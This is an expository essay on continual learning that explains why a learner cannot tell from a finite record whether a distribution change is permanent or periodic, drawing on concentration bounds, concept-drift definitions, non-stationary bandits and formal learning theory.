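# Permanent or periodic change in continual learning, and why an agent cannot be certain which it faces

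## The i.i.d. assumption and what is lost without it

Machine learning is the study of programs that improve at a task by fitting themselves to examples. Most of its theory describes a program that learns once, from a fixed collection of examples, and is then used in a world that stays the same. Continual learning is the harder problem of learning from a stream of examples whose source changes over time, without restarting from scratch. After a change, the learner has to consider whether the old conditions will return, a question the older theory leaves out.

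A change is permanent if the old state never returns, and periodic if the old state returns on a fixed cycle. When a café loses its student customers in July, the change is permanent if the university has closed and periodic if the students leave every July. A new owner with receipts from only one spring and one July could not tell which it was. The question does not arise under the i.i.d. assumption, which requires every observation to come from the same distribution.

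### A guarantee from 1,000 examples

Suppose the task is to predict a yes/no label Y from an input X. A probability distribution p(X, Y) gives the probability of every possible pair of input and label. The learner does not have access to p. It uses a training sample, a finite list of pairs drawn from p, to choose a predictor h, which is a rule that turns inputs into labels. The goal is generalisation, meaning a low expected error rate on new pairs from p, but we can directly observe only h's error rate on the sample.

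The two are connected by the assumption that the examples are independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d.: each example is drawn separately from one fixed distribution. Independence means knowing some of the examples doesn't help in guessing the others. Identical distribution means p is the same for the first example, the last one and those still to come. In *Machine Learning*, a textbook on the statistical theory, Seldin (2026) includes both conditions in the definition of supervised learning, before proving any results.

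Write L for the expected error rate of h and L̂ for its error rate on n examples. If the learner fixed h before looking at those examples, Hoeffding's inequality gives

P( |L − L̂| ≥ ε ) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²).

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ, the accepted risk of being misled, and solving for the margin gives ε = √( ln(2/δ) / 2n ). For 1,000 examples and 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and the margin is √(ln 40 / 2000), or about 0.043. A predictor that errs on 5% of the sample therefore has an expected error rate of at most 9.3%, with 95% confidence. As Seldin points out, the confidence refers to the random draw of the sample. L is fixed, and at most one sample in twenty would have an error rate that differs from it by more than the margin. If the learner instead uses the sample to pick the best of 1,000 candidate predictors, the margin grows only to about 0.073.

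### Where the two halves of the assumption enter

The proof shows how each half of the i.i.d. assumption is used. Let Z₁ to Zₙ be the losses on the n examples, each 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, and let S be the amount by which their sum exceeds its expected value. We want to bound the chance that S is at least nε. For any positive λ, Markov's inequality (a non-negative quantity reaches the value a with probability at most its expectation divided by a) bounds this chance by the expectation of e^(λS), divided by e^(λnε). Because S is a sum over examples, e^(λS) is a product of n factors. The examples are independent, so the expectation of this product equals the product of the expectations. Each of these is at most e^(λ²/8), so the chance is at most e^(nλ²/8 − λnε). The best choice, λ = 4ε, gives e^(−2nε²), and including deviations below the expected value doubles this bound.

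Without independence, the product cannot be split into separate factors, so the proof fails, and the conclusion can fail too. For example, suppose we toss a fair coin once and write down the result 1,000 times, using 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The list is as long as a large sample, but its average is 0 or 1 rather than close to one half.

In its general form, the inequality also covers independent examples with different distributions, and the sample average then lies close to the average of their separate expectations. The examples need to share a distribution when one draws a conclusion about the next example from the source of these ones. Seldin explicitly assumes that the losses on the sample have the same distribution as the loss on any future example. This is a premise about the future, and no amount of past data proves it. Sometimes using the predictor makes it false. Seldin's example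 is congestion forecasts for a network link, which stop being valid once someone uses them to reroute the traffic.

### Two rules and 200 days

Consider a stream of ten examples a day. Each input is a number between −1 and 1, as often positive as negative. Under rule A, the label is yes for positive inputs and no for negative ones. Rule B reverses these labels. Under either rule, 5% of the labels are flipped at random. Rule A holds on days 1 to 100 and rule B on days 101 to 200. Today is day 200.

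Under rule A, noise makes a predictor that follows the sign err 5% of the time. By the end of day 100 it has seen 1,000 examples, and the bound places its error rate within about 4.3 percentage points of the rate in the sample. On day 101 the rule changes, and the predictor errs 95% of the time. The bound is still correct for the distribution of the first 100 days, but it has no term for a change of rule, so it could not indicate that one was coming.

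Collecting more data does not fix this as long as the learner still treats the stream as i.i.d. Over all 200 days, the sign predictor errs on about half of 2,000 examples, and the margin shrinks to 0.030. The estimate is precise, but the predictor did not have that error rate on any day. A learner that pools the whole record does even worse. It finds yes and no equally common among the positive inputs and concludes that the input is useless, although the input predicted the label with 95% accuracy every day.

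The record of the first 200 days doesn't settle which rule will apply on day 201, because at least four possibilities fit it. Rule B may be permanent. The two rules may alternate in a 200-day cycle, in which case A returns on day 201. The cycle may be much longer, such as 1,000 days with A on the first 100 and B on the other 900. Or there may be no schedule, only a 1% chance each night that the rule switches.

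| World | When rule A returns | Error on day 201, predicting by A | Error on day 201, predicting by B |
|---|---|---|---|
| B for ever | never | 95% | 5% |
| 200-day cycle | day 201 | 5% | 95% |
| 1,000-day cycle | day 1001 | 95% | 5% |
| Random switching, 1% a night | any day, after 100 days on average | 94.1% | 5.9% |

The permanent change and the two cycles all give the same rule on each of the 200 days so far, so no test of the record can tell them apart. The permanent change and the 1,000-day cycle also give the same prediction for tomorrow, but rule A is worth remembering only under the cycle, because it would then return.

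### Names for change

A stationary process is a random sequence in which any pattern of values is as probable in one stretch as in a later stretch of equal length. Every i.i.d. sequence is stationary, but not every stationary sequence is i.i.d. Weather in which rain tends to follow rain can be stationary. The single coin toss copied out forever is also stationary, so stationarity alone does not secure the guarantee either. The stream with its fixed dates is not stationary, because a positive input with the label yes has a probability of 47.5% on day 1 and 2.5% on day 101.

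Distribution shift is a difference between the distribution a model learned from and the one it now faces. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) sets out the usual classification, which is based on two ways of splitting the joint distribution, P(X, Y) = P(Y|X)P(X) = P(X|Y)P(Y). In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes while the relation of label to input, P(Y|X), stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images that has to work at night. In label shift, the frequency of the labels, P(Y), changes while the distribution of inputs for each label, P(X|Y), stays the same, as when a disease spreads but its symptoms don't change. In concept shift, often called concept drift, P(Y|X) changes while P(X) stays the same.

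The move from rule A to rule B is pure concept shift, so a monitor that tracked only the inputs would detect no change on day 101. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) notes that detecting changes in P(Y|X) typically requires labelled data.

None of these definitions specifies whether an earlier distribution returns. The survey *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (2022) lists "permanent drift" among the names for a change in P(Y|X), but the formula beside it only compares the distributions at two times, so a periodic change satisfies it too. The survey also has a category of recurring drift, where an earlier concept reappears after an interval. An observer who has only the data can apply that label only after the concept has reappeared, which is too late to help on day 200.

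Definitions of drift differ on whether seasonal change counts. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) gives the seasons as an example of recurring drift. *Learning from Data Streams* (2022) defines drift as unforeseeable change, so it treats hotter summers and cooler winters as "just part of the concept". The disagreement is about more than terminology, because someone who knows the calendar can include the return of summer in the rule to be learned, but a learner in its first autumn cannot.

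### Keeping the old and learning the new

*Continual Learning* (Verwimp, Aljundi and colleagues, 2023) describes the field's aim as accumulating knowledge from a stream of data while forgetting little and adapting smoothly to new circumstances. Neural networks have trouble both retaining what they have learned and adapting smoothly.

Catastrophic forgetting is the sharp loss of earlier skills when a neural network trains on new data. A network stores what it has learned in one shared set of weights, and ordinary training changes those weights to reduce the error on the current examples. In 1989 McCloskey and Cohen taught a small network to add one to single digits, then began teaching it to add two. After one round of training on the new sums, it could no longer answer the old ones properly. Forgetting also occurs in large language models. *A Deafening Silence* (2026) reports, from experiments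 on models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, that it is concentrated in the output weights for tokens (words or pieces of words) that rarely occur in the new data. The knowledge most affected is therefore knowledge that the current data rarely uses, which is also the knowledge an agent cannot be certain it will need again.

Performance can drop even when the knowledge remains. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) cites experiments in which a different prompt or brief training on a few old examples restored a lost capability. An accuracy score taken at one moment therefore cannot show whether knowledge has been erased or is still present but hidden.

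Loss of plasticity is the declining ability of a neural network to learn new things after long training. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, trained networks on a long series of equally hard tasks, each requiring them to tell two classes of images apart. The networks reached up to 88% accuracy on early tasks, but by the 2,000th task they did about as well as a simple linear model, or worse. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained language models on eight languages in rotation and tested after each round how efficiently a copy of the model could learn Vietnamese. Models with 5 and 12 million parameters began to get worse at learning it right after the first round, and one with 83 million only after the seventh. The decline also occurred when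 the mixture of languages stayed fixed, so plasticity loss does not require a change in the data distribution.

The tension between retaining and learning is called the stability–plasticity dilemma. Extra capacity does not resolve it. In the stream of rules A and B, the same input calls for opposite answers, so a predictor that gives one answer per input has to give up A to follow B, however large it is. A learner can store the A predictor separately, using more memory, but then it needs a way to tell when to use it. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) treats overwriting as harmful only when it damages abilities that still apply or "may be needed again". By that standard, erasing rule A on day 200 is reasonable if B holds forever. In the 200-day cycle it is a mistake, because rule A returns the next day, and the learner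 errs 95% of the time and has to relearn from scratch a rule it had known for 100 days.

The same judgement is implicit in ordinary evaluations. Verwimp and colleagues recount an experiment by Lazaridou and others on a language model trained on news from 1969 to 2017. Updating it with newer articles lowered its perplexity, a measure of error in predicting text, by 10% on the years 2018 and 2019, but raised it by 5% on earlier years. With every year weighted equally, the update made the model worse. However, weighting the years equally amounts to forecasting that articles from 1975 will come up as often as articles from 2019. A user who expects only new articles should count the update as a success.

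## What it means to say that a world has changed

In the stream of rules A and B, it seemed clear that the distribution had changed because the example specified its distributions. Outside such examples, people observe only outcomes. Several accounts of the hidden distributions can fit the same outcomes equally well, even though some include a change and others do not.

### One arm, two verdicts

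The disagreement is easiest to see in a bandit problem, where an agent repeatedly chooses among several actions, called arms, and sees only the reward of the arm it chose. Researchers usually call a bandit non-stationary if its reward distribution changes over time. *A Definition of Non-Stationary Bandits* (Liu, Kuang and Van Roy, 2023) describes a two-armed bandit that is both stationary and non-stationary under this definition. At every step, arm 1 gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.8 and otherwise gives 0. Before each step, a fair coin toss sets arm 2's probability of giving a reward of 1 to either 0 or 1.

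Under this description, arm 2 changes constantly, since its success probability has an even chance of differing from one step to the next. But because that probability is always 0 or 1, the reward equals the result of the toss. Arm 2 therefore gives a reward of 1 half the time, independently of everything that came before, just as an arm with a fixed success probability of 0.5 would. Both descriptions meet the formal requirement that the rewards are independent given the sequence of distributions and that each reward follows its own distribution. Every bandit also has a degenerate description in which each step's distribution puts all its probability on the reward that occurred. Under that description, any bandit whose rewards vary has changed.

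The choice of description affects an agent's reward. The best policy here is to play arm 1 every time, for an average of 0.8 per step, because past tosses reveal nothing about the next one. Thompson sampling is a common method that draws a plausible success rate for each arm from the agent's current beliefs and plays the arm with the highest draw. Ordinary Thompson sampling treats arm 2 as a fair coin and never plays it. Liu and colleagues show that versions built for changing bandits instead draw arm 2's momentary success probability, which comes out as 1 at least half the time. These versions therefore play arm 2 at least half the time, and their average reward is at most 0.65 per step.

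Liu and colleagues therefore define stationarity by the rewards alone. A bandit is stationary if the rewards for any list of actions have the same joint distribution, whichever distinct time steps the actions are taken at. The fair-coin arm meets this definition, however its hidden success probability is described. Liu and colleagues also prove that if every policy produces the same distribution over histories of actions and rewards in two bandits, then either both bandits are stationary or neither is. For example, the noise in two arms' rewards might be linked on even steps and independent on odd ones. A full record of both arms would show the pattern, but an agent that sees one arm per step could never observe it, so the bandit counts as stationary.

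### Random switching and the clock

Now suppose the coin for arm 2 is tossed with only a 10% chance at each step, so the arm usually keeps its success probability. Rewards one step apart then agree 95% of the time, and rewards ten steps apart only 67% of the time. The rewards at steps 1 and 2 therefore have a different joint distribution from those at steps 1 and 11, so the bandit is non-stationary by Liu and colleagues' definition. The arm is still stationary by the weaker standard of probability theory, because the joint distribution stays the same when all the time steps shift together, as from steps 1 and 2 to steps 11 and 12.

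Min and Russo (2023), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Nonstationary Bandit Learning*, warn that "nonstationary" has two conflicting meanings. In bandit research, it means that the hidden state of the environment may differ from one time to another. In probability theory, it means that someone could predict, before seeing any data, that certain times will differ from others, as when rewards tend to be lower at night. In the probability-theory sense, a world that switches at random can therefore be stationary, while one with a predictable pattern of day and night is nonstationary.

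Whether a cycle counts as stationary also depends on what the observer knows at the start. *A Remark on Concept Drift for Dependent Data* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2023) shows that a sine wave with a uniformly random starting phase is stationary, even though two observations are almost always enough to work out the phase and so predict the rest of the wave. The same is true of the 200-day cycle of rules A and B. It is non-stationary for an observer who knows that day 1 begins a run of rule A, but stationary for one who joins on a random day. For the second observer, the two rules are equally likely on every future day until the first data arrive.

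Another of their examples shows that a stationary process can change without changing back. A fair coin sets a value to −1 or 1, and the value then flips exactly once, at a moment drawn uniformly from the period of observation. The process is stationary over that period because both values are equally likely at any moment, and the chance that the flip falls between two moments depends only on the gap between them. So even a proof that a process is stationary would not guarantee that an agent will see the old regime again.

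| Process | Does a hidden state vary? | Probability theory | Liu and colleagues' test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success probability drawn afresh every step | depends on the description | stationary | stationary |
| Drawn afresh with a 10% chance per step | yes | stationary | non-stationary |
| Day and night, starting hour known | yes | non-stationary | non-stationary |
| Day and night, starting hour random | yes | stationary | non-stationary |
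| One flip at a random moment | yes | stationary | non-stationary |

Hinder and colleagues conclude that stationarity is the wrong test for drift in a single stream, because it averages over all the runs a process could have produced and a learner has only one. They propose testing for consistency instead. A run is consistent, relative to a class of models, if a single model from the class fits all of it as well as separate models fitted to separate stretches. A sine wave, for example, is consistent relative to sine curves but not relative to constants. On this view, a change is whatever the learner's models cannot fit without retraining, so two learners with different models can disagree about whether the same stream has changed and both be right.

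### Turning a changing world into a fixed one

Any changing world can be described as a fixed one if the description includes more detail. One way is to record the time T at which each example X occurred. *A probability theoretic approach to drifting data in continuous time domains* (2019) treats the pairs (X, T) as draws from one joint distribution and proves that drift exists exactly when X and T are statistically dependent. *Causal Explanation of Concept Drift* (2025) builds on this result. In the stream of rules A and B, if we pick one of the 200 days at random and then an example from that day, the triple of input, label and day has a fixed distribution. A predictor that receives the day as an input can keep its error rate at 5% throughout.

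This does not help with day 201, which has probability zero under that joint distribution. Whether the data cover day 201 depends on how T measures time. If T counts days within a 200-day cycle, day 201 is day 1 again and the data cover it, but if T is the calendar date, no value ever repeats. Choosing how to measure T therefore means assuming whether the past will return, and the first 200 days are consistent with either choice. Learners that take time as an input also make this assumption.

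The other way is to add a hidden state. *Concept-drifting Data Streams are Time Series; The Case for Continuous Adaptation* (2018) describes the current concept as a hidden variable that depends on its own previous value. In the world that switches at random, the hidden state is A or B, and the chance of a switch is the same every night. A permanent change fits the same form if the world can move from A to B but not back, and the two cycles need only a hidden counter of days. So all four worlds that fitted the 200-day record are fixed mechanisms with a hidden state.

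Researchers describe a changing world in two ways. The survey *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026) includes in its definition of non-stationarity any difference between steps in the rules that generate outcomes or rewards. In *Forager*, a test environment for agents that learn from rewards, Tang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) treat changing rewards as a form of partial observability, since something the agent cannot see drives the change. To that extent, whether the world changes depends on how we describe it, but whether the hidden state can return to an earlier value does not. Under either description, a hidden state that has moved from A to B can return to A only if there is a way out of B.

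### Exact definitions

The definitions of change used here draw mostly on *Characterizing Concept Drift* (Webb, Hyde and colleagues, 2015). Let Pₜ be the distribution of examples at time t, and let D be a measure of distance between distributions that is zero only when they are equal. A regime is a stretch of time, at least φ long, during which Pₜ stays the same. Suppose a regime with distribution P ends at time c and another, with distribution P′, follows.

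| Kind of change | Condition |
|---|---|
| Permanent | no regime after c has distribution P |
| Recurring | some later regime has distribution P, so D = 0 between the two |
| Periodic | for some fixed length m, Pₜ₊ₘ = Pₜ at every time t |
| Gradual | the passage from P to P′ takes longer than δ, and within it the distribution moves by at most μ in any interval of length ν |

Permanent and recurring are exact opposites, and every periodic change is also recurring. "Gradual" describes the speed of a change, so a gradual change can be either permanent or recurring. A climate may warm slowly and stay warm, or temperatures may fall slowly from summer to winter and then rise again. Webb and colleagues define recurring drift and several types of cyclical drift but have no category for permanent change. They also let the analyst choose the values of φ, δ, μ and ν, reasoning that suitable values differ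 between fields.

The condition for periodic change is strict. Winter comes every year, but the cold does not always start on the same date, so Pₜ₊₃₆₅ = Pₜ fails on some days. Webb and colleagues define a looser condition, fixed-frequency drift, which requires the old regime, shifted forward by m, to overlap with its successor in the next cycle. A winter that begins a week late still meets this condition.

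Whether a change counts as recurring can depend on the minimum length φ. In one of Webb and colleagues' examples, engineers replace a faulty sensor and switch the old and new devices on and off during testing, running the new one more and more of the time. The old regime returns several times if φ is shorter than a test run, but a longer φ makes the whole episode one long transition, which Webb and colleagues call probabilistic drift. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* uses "gradual" only for this coexistence of two models and calls a smooth change of parameters "incremental".

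### Hard cases for "permanent"

In the 1,000-day cycle, rule A returns on day 1001. An agent that goes out of service on day 600 cannot distinguish this from a permanent change, and it would lose nothing by treating it as one. An agent that runs for 2,000 days would lose something, because rule A returns while it is still running. It is therefore useful to define permanence within a horizon H: a change at time c is permanent if the old regime does not return between c and c + H. Li (2026) observes in *Poincaré Meets Bellman* that a finite cyclic system can have an arbitrarily long period, so a guarantee that the old regime will return does not limit how long it takes. Some authors choose a very short horizon. *A Survey on Concept Drift in Process Mining* (2021) calls changes permanent if they "are persistent and stay for a while", unlike momentary changes, which affect only a few cases. A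 seasonal change can count as permanent in that sense.

A regime may return slightly altered. Suppose that rule A comes back with its boundary between yes and no at 0.1 instead of 0, and that the inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1. The distance from the old regime is not zero, so by the exact definition rule A has not returned. If it never does, the change was permanent. Yet the stored predictor for A errs on only 9.5% of examples, against 90.5% for the predictor for B, so deleting it because of the definition would be a mistake. In practice people use a looser standard. *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (2026), for example, describes dynamics as recurring when a drifting hidden parameter revisits similar values.

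The natural fix is to replace D = 0 with D ≤ ε for some tolerance ε, but, as Li notes, approximate similarity is not transitive. If the boundary moves by another 0.1 at each return, every version of rule A is close to the one before. After ten returns the boundary is at 1, the rule gives "no" for every input, and the original predictor is right only half the time. Whether rule A has "come back" at the tenth return therefore depends on whether we compare it with the ninth version or the first.

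An agent may miss a return to earlier conditions for two different reasons. The return may be so brief that no example falls within it. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) calls a difference of this sort an artifact of the formal model, and an agent loses nothing by missing it. The agent's own behaviour may also hide the return. If arm 2 of a bandit stops giving rewards and the agent then plays only arm 1, it will not find out that arm 2 has recovered, even if the recovery lasts for years. The agent therefore cannot distinguish a bandit whose arm 2 recovers from one whose arm 2 has failed permanently. The two bandits still differ by Liu and colleagues' criterion, which compares histories under every possible policy, because a policy that occasionally tried arm 2 would tell them apart.

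Whether a change is permanent also depends on which variables are in the description. When the café's students return in autumn, they may order as they did in spring, but at higher prices. The joint distribution of orders and prices has then changed permanently, while the relation between term dates and the number of customers has returned. "The change is permanent" is therefore short for a statement that specifies an aspect of the world, a tolerance and a horizon. On day 200 of the 1,000-day cycle, it is true that the labelling rule will not return to A within 800 days, but false that it will never return.

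### Small agents in large worlds

The descriptions so far have been an outside observer's. An agent also has its own description of the world, which is limited by its memory. *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Marklund and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an agent that predicts electricity prices in a market with two seasons, each with its own fixed pattern. A large agent that receives the season as an input learns both patterns and then has nothing more to learn. An agent whose network is too small for both does better by relearning each pattern when its season arrives, so it never stops adapting, even though the market is the same for both agents. Kumar and colleagues compare the small agent to a person who has to relearn every year how to fill in the same tax form.

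The same thing can happen without seasons, because an agent has to compress its history into an internal state of limited size, and the compression may discard whatever distinguishes one situation from another. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025) states that a process can be stationary given its complete history and still appear non-stationary relative to the agent's compressed state. In the 200-day cycle, an agent that remembers 50 days encounters what looks like a new rule every 100 days, while one that remembers 1,000 days and keeps count of them can see a single regular pattern.

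This line of thought is called the big world hypothesis. Khurram Javed used the term in a seminar in March 2023 (Amii, *AI Seminar Series 2023 Khurram Javed*, 2023), and he and Sutton published a paper on the hypothesis in 2024. It holds that in many decision problems "the agent is orders of magnitude smaller than the environment", as quoted in a University of Edinburgh lecture. Such an agent cannot represent the best policy, so it must use an approximation that suits its present surroundings and revise it as they change. *To Retain or to Adapt?* (2026) takes the hypothesis to mean that continual learning is a problem of tracking rather than memorisation.

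*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) argues that bigger computers will not make the problem go away. Earlier work imposed a limit on the agent by hand, for example on its memory or energy use, which the paper considers ad hoc and a barrier to the benefits of scale. The paper instead makes the agent part of its environment. Its example is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of cells that all follow one simple rule and that can, in principle, run any program. An agent that runs on the grid occupies finitely many cells, so the world is always larger than the agent, even though the rule never changes.

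The paper also proves that an agent in this setting does worse if it stops learning, but the proof relies on a special objective called interactivity, which rewards behaviour that grows more complex while remaining predictable from the agent's past. If the goal is instead to predict prices in a market with two seasons, a large enough agent can finish learning. An agent smaller than the world therefore has to keep adapting only if the part of the world that matters to its task also exceeds its capacity.

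Experiments in Forager suggest that a world can seem to change because the agent lacks information, some of which it can recover. The agent gathers mushrooms on a grid that wraps around at the edges, and sees only a small patch at a time. Tang and colleagues found that networks without memory lost plasticity, and that the usual remedies helped only partly. An internal summary of earlier observations helped most, either a simple fading trace or a recurrent network (one that feeds its own state back in at each step). Agents with such a summary could keep up with their surroundings, but still did worse than hand-built search strategies.

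The objection to this view is that it makes non-stationarity a property of the agent rather than the world. If a fixed market counts as changing for one agent but not for another, then adding memory to the first agent would make the market stop changing, which seems odd. "Non-stationary" would just mean that a task is too hard for the agent. Hyvärinen, of the University of Helsinki, leans towards a view of this kind and does not treat non-stationarity as a separate problem, since an agent with enough data and computation could predict the changes.

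The relative notion is the useful one for designing a learner, because an engineer has to build for a particular agent. But it cannot replace the question about the world. More memory would remove the apparent change in the two-season market, where the pattern is already in the record but the small agent cannot hold it. More memory would not help the new owner of the café, who lacks the data that Hyvärinen's condition also requires.

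## Why no finite record shows that a change is permanent

If the students come back in the autumn, the café's new owner will know that the change was not permanent. If they stay away, they may still return the following year, or the year after that, so no number of receipts can prove that they have gone for good.

### Two worlds with one record

To simplify the argument, suppose the learner sees directly each day which rule holds, A or B, so its record after n days is a list of n letters. This is easier than learning from the original noisy labels, so anything the learner cannot establish from the list, it could not establish from those labels either. Rule A held at first, and rule B has held since the change. A procedure takes the list and returns one of two verdicts, "permanent" or "not permanent".

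1. For any such list there is a possible world in which B lasts for ever, and another in which A returns on day n + 1.
2. Both worlds produce the same list over the first n days.
3. A procedure that reads only the list gives the same verdict in both.
4. "A never returns" is true in one world and false in the other.

The verdict is therefore wrong in one of the two worlds. Randomizing the procedure does not help. If it gives the verdict "permanent" with probability p on this list, it errs with probability p in the world where A returns and 1 − p in the world where B lasts, and at least one of these probabilities is 1/2 or more. The procedure can avoid error entirely only by withholding the verdict for as long as B lasts.

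On day 200 the list is 100 As followed by 100 Bs, which fits both the permanent change and the 200-day cycle. A cautious engineer might demand more evidence, say 900 days of B, before accepting that the change is permanent. The engineer would then accept it on day 1,000, the last day before A returns in the 1,000-day cycle. Every other threshold fails in the same way, because for any n above 100 there is a cycle of exactly n days with A on the first 100. A can therefore return in a perfectly regular world, not just a lawless or contrived one.

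Philosophers have long made this kind of argument. In the second century, Sextus Empiricus argued that anyone who infers a general rule from cases either reviews only some of them, and may have missed a counterexample, or tries to review them all, which is impossible (quoted in Schulte and Juhl, 1996, *Epistemology, Reliable Inquiry and Topology*). David Hume's problem of induction starts from the same observation. Hume divided the objects of enquiry into relations of ideas and matters of fact (quoted in Kelly and Genin, 2017, *What is Statistical Deduction?*), and "A never returns" is a matter of fact about days that nobody has seen yet. He concluded that such generalisations have no justification beyond habit (Schulte, 2001, *Means-Ends Epistemology*). The two-world argument has a weaker conclusion, because it rules out certainty but leaves open whether some ways of guessing are better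 than others.

### What a record can prove and what it can refute

Formal learning theory studies which questions a learner can answer from a growing list of observations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) traces it to work by Hilary Putnam and Mark Gold in the 1960s, which philosophers such as Kevin Kelly and Oliver Schulte later developed. Its basic object is the data stream, an infinite sequence of observations, each of which is an A or a B here. A hypothesis is the set of data streams on which it is true, and background knowledge is the set of streams that the learner considers possible.

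A hypothesis is verifiable with certainty if, whenever it is true, some finite record rules out every possible stream on which it is false. It is refutable with certainty if its negation is verifiable with certainty, and decidable with certainty if it is both verifiable and refutable with certainty.

Each day after the change on which A holds counts as one return. "A never returns" is refutable, because if it is false, A holds on some later day, and observing A on that day refutes it. The two-world argument shows that it is not verifiable. "A returns at least once" is its negation, so a single day of A verifies it and no finite run of Bs refutes it. "A never returns" has the same structure as Schulte and Juhl's standard example, "all swans are white", with days of B in place of white swans.

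An agent can refute the claim that a change is permanent only if it observes the change reverse. Schulte and Juhl assume that if a non-white swan exists, it will eventually appear in the data. A bandit agent that has stopped playing an arm breaks this assumption, because it can't see whether the arm's rewards have changed back. It therefore can't be certain that the change was temporary, which is the only certainty a finite record could have given it.

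One return proves that a change is recurring, but not that it is periodic. "A returns every 200 days forever" is again a claim about all future days, so one missed return would refute it, but no number of returns on schedule can verify it. The philosopher Charles Peirce imagined an ancient Greek who had seen the tide rise every half-day, tested the pattern and provisionally accepted that it would never stop. Lin's *Convergence to the Truth* uses this case to introduce Peirce's view that the Greek's induction is justified because the method, if he persists in it, must eventually correct any error it leads him into.

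Learning theorists have precisely defined a standard weaker than certainty, called decidability in the limit. Suppose a method gives a verdict on a hypothesis after every observation. It decides the hypothesis in the limit if, on every possible stream, its verdicts eventually stop changing and the final verdict is correct. "A never returns" is decidable in this sense because a method can declare it true until A appears and false from then on. "A returns on exactly one day" is also decidable in the limit, even though it is neither verifiable nor refutable. The method declares it true whenever A has returned on exactly one day so far, and false otherwise.

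If every sequence of As and Bs is possible after day 200, the claims compare as follows.

| Claim | Verifiable | Refutable | Decidable in the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A holds on day 201 | yes | yes | yes |
| A never returns | no | yes | yes |
| A returns at least once | yes | no | yes |
| The 200-day cycle continues for ever | no | yes | yes |
| A returns on exactly one day | no | no | yes |
| A returns infinitely often | no | no | no |

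The last row needs its own proof. For any method that declares each day whether A returns "finitely often" or "infinitely often", we can build a stream on which it fails. The day after each declaration of "finitely often" is an A, and the day after each declaration of "infinitely often" is a B. If the method settles on "finitely often", every later day is an A, so A returns infinitely often. If it settles on "infinitely often", every later day is a B, so A returns only finitely often. If it never settles, it fails by definition.

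Schulte and Juhl give this proof for the question of whether there are finitely many kinds of elementary particle, using an imaginary demon who decides when physicists discover a new one. The demon need not exist, because the proof specifies a particular stream for each method, and the method fails if that stream is the actual one.

They also state that a hypothesis is decidable in the limit exactly when both it and its negation are countable disjunctions, "H₁ or H₂ or H₃ …", of refutable hypotheses. "A returns only finitely often" has this form, since it means "A never returns, or returns at most once, or at most twice, …". Its negation, "A returns infinitely often", does not, so neither hypothesis is decidable in the limit.

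### Right without knowing it

Now suppose the learner knows that either B holds forever from some day on, whatever happened before, or the rules repeat in a cycle of some fixed length. It can then decide in the limit whether A returns infinitely often, but not by the most obvious method.

No finite record can refute either hypothesis, because any such record could be followed by B for ever or could be the first round of a cycle. A learner that starts with the wrong hypothesis and keeps it until the data refute it will therefore keep it permanently. The *Stanford Encyclopedia* makes the same point with the hypotheses that all but finitely many swans are white and that all but finitely many are black, since any finite number of counterexamples to either can be counted as exceptions.

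The remedy is to split both hypotheses into exact streams. An exact stream specifies the rule for every day, so if it is false, some day refutes it. A single list can include, for each number s in turn, every cycle of s days and then every stream that consists of s days of any history followed by B forever. Each s adds only finitely many streams, so every candidate has a place on the list. The learner always names the first stream on the list that fits the record.

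On day 1 this learner answers "A for ever", which is a cycle of one day. On day 101 it switches to "B for ever from day 101", and it still gives that answer on day 200. If the change is permanent, the learner has been right since day 101. If the true pattern is the 200-day cycle, the A on day 201 rules out "B for ever from day 101", and the learner switches to the first remaining item that fits, which is the correct 200-day cycle. If the true pattern is the 1,000-day cycle, the learner keeps its wrong answer for 900 days and is right from day 1,001.

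The method works whichever candidate is true. The true stream is on the list, with only finitely many streams before it. Each earlier stream that differs from it first differs on some day, and once the last of these days has passed, the learner names the true stream forever. Schulte and Juhl call this a "conjectures and refutations" method, after Karl Popper.

However, the learner never knows that it has settled on the right answer. On day 5,000 of a permanent change it has been right for 4,900 days, and the 5,000-day cycle still fits everything it has seen. No signal could reliably show that the learner has settled, because a signal that came on during a run of Bs would also come on in a world where A returned the next day. The encyclopedia quotes William James's remark that "no bell tolls" when science has found the right answer. Lin distinguishes uniform convergence, which would fix in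 advance an amount of evidence that is enough in every possible world, from pointwise convergence, which requires only that some amount is enough in each world. Only pointwise convergence is possible here, and the amount of evidence needed can differ without limit from one world to the next.

The guarantee also holds only if the true stream is on the list. If the rule switches with a 1% chance each night, then with probability one the stream neither follows a cycle nor stays at B for ever from some day on. The learner then discards one item after another and never settles. The problem was solvable because the learner knew that the world was either permanent or cyclic, and it did not learn this from the 200 days.

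### Goodman's riddle and the appeal to simplicity

Nelson Goodman's "new riddle of induction" shows why 100 days under the same rule are not enough reason to expect the rule to stay the same, and so to favour "B for ever". Goodman defined a colour word, "grue", that applies to things examined before some time t if they are green and to all other things if they are blue. Every green emerald examined before t is also grue, so the same observations fit both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", although the two imply different colours for an emerald first examined after t.

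The same construction works on rules. Let rule C be rule B up to day 200 and rule A afterwards. Rules B and C have then both held from day 101 to day 200. A learner who expects C to continue expects the labels of rule A on day 201, yet can claim to be predicting no change. Now let rule D be rule A up to day 200 and rule B afterwards. In terms of C and D, expecting B to continue means expecting a switch from C to D after day 200. "Expect things to stay the same" therefore gives no guidance until someone has chosen which descriptions determine what counts as the same.

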